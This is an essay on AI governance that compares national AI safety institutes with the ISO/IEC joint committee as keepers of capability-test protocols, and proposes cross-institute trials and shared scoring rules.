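Any capability limit will need a measurement protocol and someone to keep the protocol up to date. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers two main candidates for that job. One is the national AI institutes, government bodies with their own technical staff, some of which test frontier models. The other is the joint AI committee of two private standards organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

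The ISO/IEC committee has the broader membership. National delegations have equal votes, and the committee has already published standards on terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks. But it works slowly and depends on proposals from its members, and most of its standards cost money to read. It typically revises a standard every five years, although it can start sooner, so a hacking test that goes out of date within a year would usually not be revised until years later.

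The 2024 paper rates three possible groups on how fast they can respond, how widely others would accept their work, and how much expertise they have. These ratings are judgements made when only a few countries had institutes.

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds and tests |
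| The United States and China, perhaps with those signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Broad membership, as in the ISO/IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared technical methods that need wide participation |

The middle row looks well chosen, since the United States and China have since agreed to create an incident channel but remain far apart on limits. For now, the institutes are the better choice for tests because they can revise a protocol quickly and try it on real models.

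Schuett and colleagues would object that even government guidance on evaluations should stay general, because developers are better at elicitation, which means getting the best performance from a model. By contrast, a plan by NIST, the American standards agency, lists shared testing practices among the topics that are urgent and ready for standards. A protocol could satisfy both views by fixing the tasks, scoring and record-keeping while leaving the elicitation methods open. The developer and an institute would each test the model, and the higher score would count, so the developer would gain nothing from a half-hearted attempt.

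The institutes' international network could run regular trials in which several members test the same model, much as bank supervisors have several banks assess the same portfolio. Suppose the proposed limit is success on 30% of tasks, and three institutes report scores of 22–26% while two report 41–44%. Whether the model passed would depend on which institute tested it, so the test protocol would need more work. The network could publish each version of the protocol with a date and the results of its latest trial.

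A government can change an institute's priorities or cut its budget, and countries outside the network may not accept the institute's tests. The ISO/IEC committee could help by adopting the parts of the testing requirements that change slowly, such as definitions, report formats and procedures for checking testers, while the institutes update the test tasks.

National regulators should still decide whether passing a test satisfies the law. Schuett and colleagues recommend this kind of control wherever a standards body might come to serve the industry's interests. It would also let a regulator reject a protocol that developers had learned to game.
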